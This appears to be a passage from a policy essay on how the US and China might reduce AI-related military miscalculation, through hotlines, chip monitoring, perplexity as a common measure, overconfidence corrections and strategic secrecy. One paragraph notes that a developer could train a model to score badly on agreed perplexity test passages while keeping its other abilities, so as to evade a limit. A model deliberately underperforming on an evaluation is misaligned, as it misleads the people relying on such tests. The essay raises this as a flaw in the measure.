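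Advance notice worked for armies because governments could agree on what to count. In 1986 NATO, the Warsaw Pact and Europe's neutral states promised 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops. It is hard to think of a similar threshold for a software update. A threshold for large drone exercises would be easier to define, and notice might keep a rival from mistaking an exercise for an attack. But a state can also disguise preparations for an attack as an exercise, as Egypt did in 1973.

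A hotline is most useful after an accident. Suppose a drone from country A hits a patrol boat, and its rival B thinks there is a 20% chance that an attack has begun and an 80% chance that the software failed. Suppose also that A would call to explain 90% of the time after a software failure, and would call with a false excuse 50% of the time after a deliberate attack. A call should then lower B's estimate of the chance of an attack from 20% to about 12%, and silence should raise it to about 56%.

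A hotline that nobody answers could be worse than no hotline. According to the Pentagon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements about the new AI channel don't identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If trade officials run the channel, they may be slow to hear about a mistake in a military command, such as the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo.

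A channel for reporting failures to a rival will probably carry mostly news of failures the rival has already noticed. A state has little reason to tell its rival about a fault in its drones that the rival hasn't seen.

Outside evaluation is hard to arrange even between companies. According to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, but did not. Rival militaries would have far more to hide than two companies in the same country whose models were already on sale.

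Bessent's more modest aim is for the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This should reduce accidents, but it could raise the risk of war if the methods were used on weapons. Better tests would help each side learn whether its own weapons work, and the risk of war can rise when only a weapon's owner learns this. The methods would make a settlement easier only if the two sides also shared some results.

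One advantage of monitoring hardware is that chips are physical objects and can be counted. Suppose B can account for 95% of A's one million AI chips. The other 50,000 might be too few for A to keep up with the leading models, but they would be far more than A needs to train its drones' recognition software. B would therefore learn more from monitoring about a race towards superintelligence than about a battle for the island. B would also learn where A's data centres are, which A might refuse to disclose if it feared sabotage.

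### A common yardstick

Rivals could also disagree less if they measured AI in the same way. For language models, one option is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, a tester has the model read a passage and assign a probability to each possible next word, then records the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If these are 1/2 for one word and 1/8 for another, their geometric mean is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

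Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, appeals to rivals because a tester can calculate it without seeing how the model works. The tester needs only some text that the model hasn't seen before and the probabilities the model assigns to the words in it. The two sides would have to use the same text, because computer code is easier to predict than poetry, and agree on how to divide it into words.

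But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and it is easy to manipulate. Developers also improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at breaking into networks without improving its ability to predict text. If two governments agreed to limit models by their perplexity, a developer could train a model to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other abilities alone.

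These weaknesses seem to rule out using perplexity alone, though it might still be useful alongside other tests. A more basic problem between militaries is that perplexity measures the wrong thing. B wants to know how many of A's drones would get through B's jamming, and a language model's perplexity is irrelevant to that. A relevant test would have to include B's jammers, so B would have to hand one over.

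### What a state can do alone

A government can also reduce its own errors, starting with overconfidence, without its rival's cooperation. In Friedman's survey, a two-minute warning about overconfidence cut the average distance of officials' answers from 50% by about a sixth. Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning at 62%, and war would cost each of them 0.1. Their estimates add up to 124%, but a deal acceptable to both requires a total of no more than 120%. If a warning cut each estimate's distance from 50% in the same proportion as in the survey, each would fall to just under 60%, and a deal would become possible. If each side started at 78%, the same warning would leave their estimates far too high for a deal.

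Independent review can correct larger errors, but much depends on how the reviewers work. When the CIA reviewed Soviet troop numbers, it asked where each number came from, and its review made the American estimate more accurate. Team B's challenge to the estimate of Soviet missile accuracy made that estimate worse. The CIA's approach seems a better model for AI, where one impressive test score can be repeated in several reports before it reaches a minister.

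Reviewers also have to be independent of one another. If two analysts each miss one false report in five, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same false report only one time in 25. Analysts who check a report with the same chatbot may well make the same mistake.

The obvious places for the United States to start are the Pentagon's weapons-testing office and net assessment work, both of which it cut back in 2025. A state can also make its rival's misjudgments less dangerous by adding older defences, such as mines and artillery, that don't depend on AI.

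Most of these steps make leaders less sure of themselves, which usually makes them more cautious. However, a review that finds a force stronger than its leaders thought can have the opposite effect.

### Why some secrets may help keep the peace

In the earlier example of deterrence, B doesn't attack if it thinks the drones are 50% likely to work, because it then puts its chance of success at only 45%. If both sides can see whether the drones work, half the time B will learn that they don't. Its chance of success is then 70%, and it attacks. Complete openness therefore leads to war half the time in a situation where uncertainty had prevented it.

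This assumes that B can only attack or do nothing. If the two sides can bargain, a weak A gives up part of what it has and there is no war. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest where a dispute is hard to settle by compromise and where both sides are about equally uninformed, and it is weak when one side knows much more than the other.

The case for secrecy is strongest for nuclear forces. A state that published the positions of its mobile missiles would invite a first strike, and Geist argues that AI may help such missiles stay hidden. But Chinese researchers fear that American AI will find China's missiles. If they are wrong, the United States might want to reassure China so that it has less reason to launch on warning. To do that convincingly, the United States would have to show China the limits of sensors it might need in a war.
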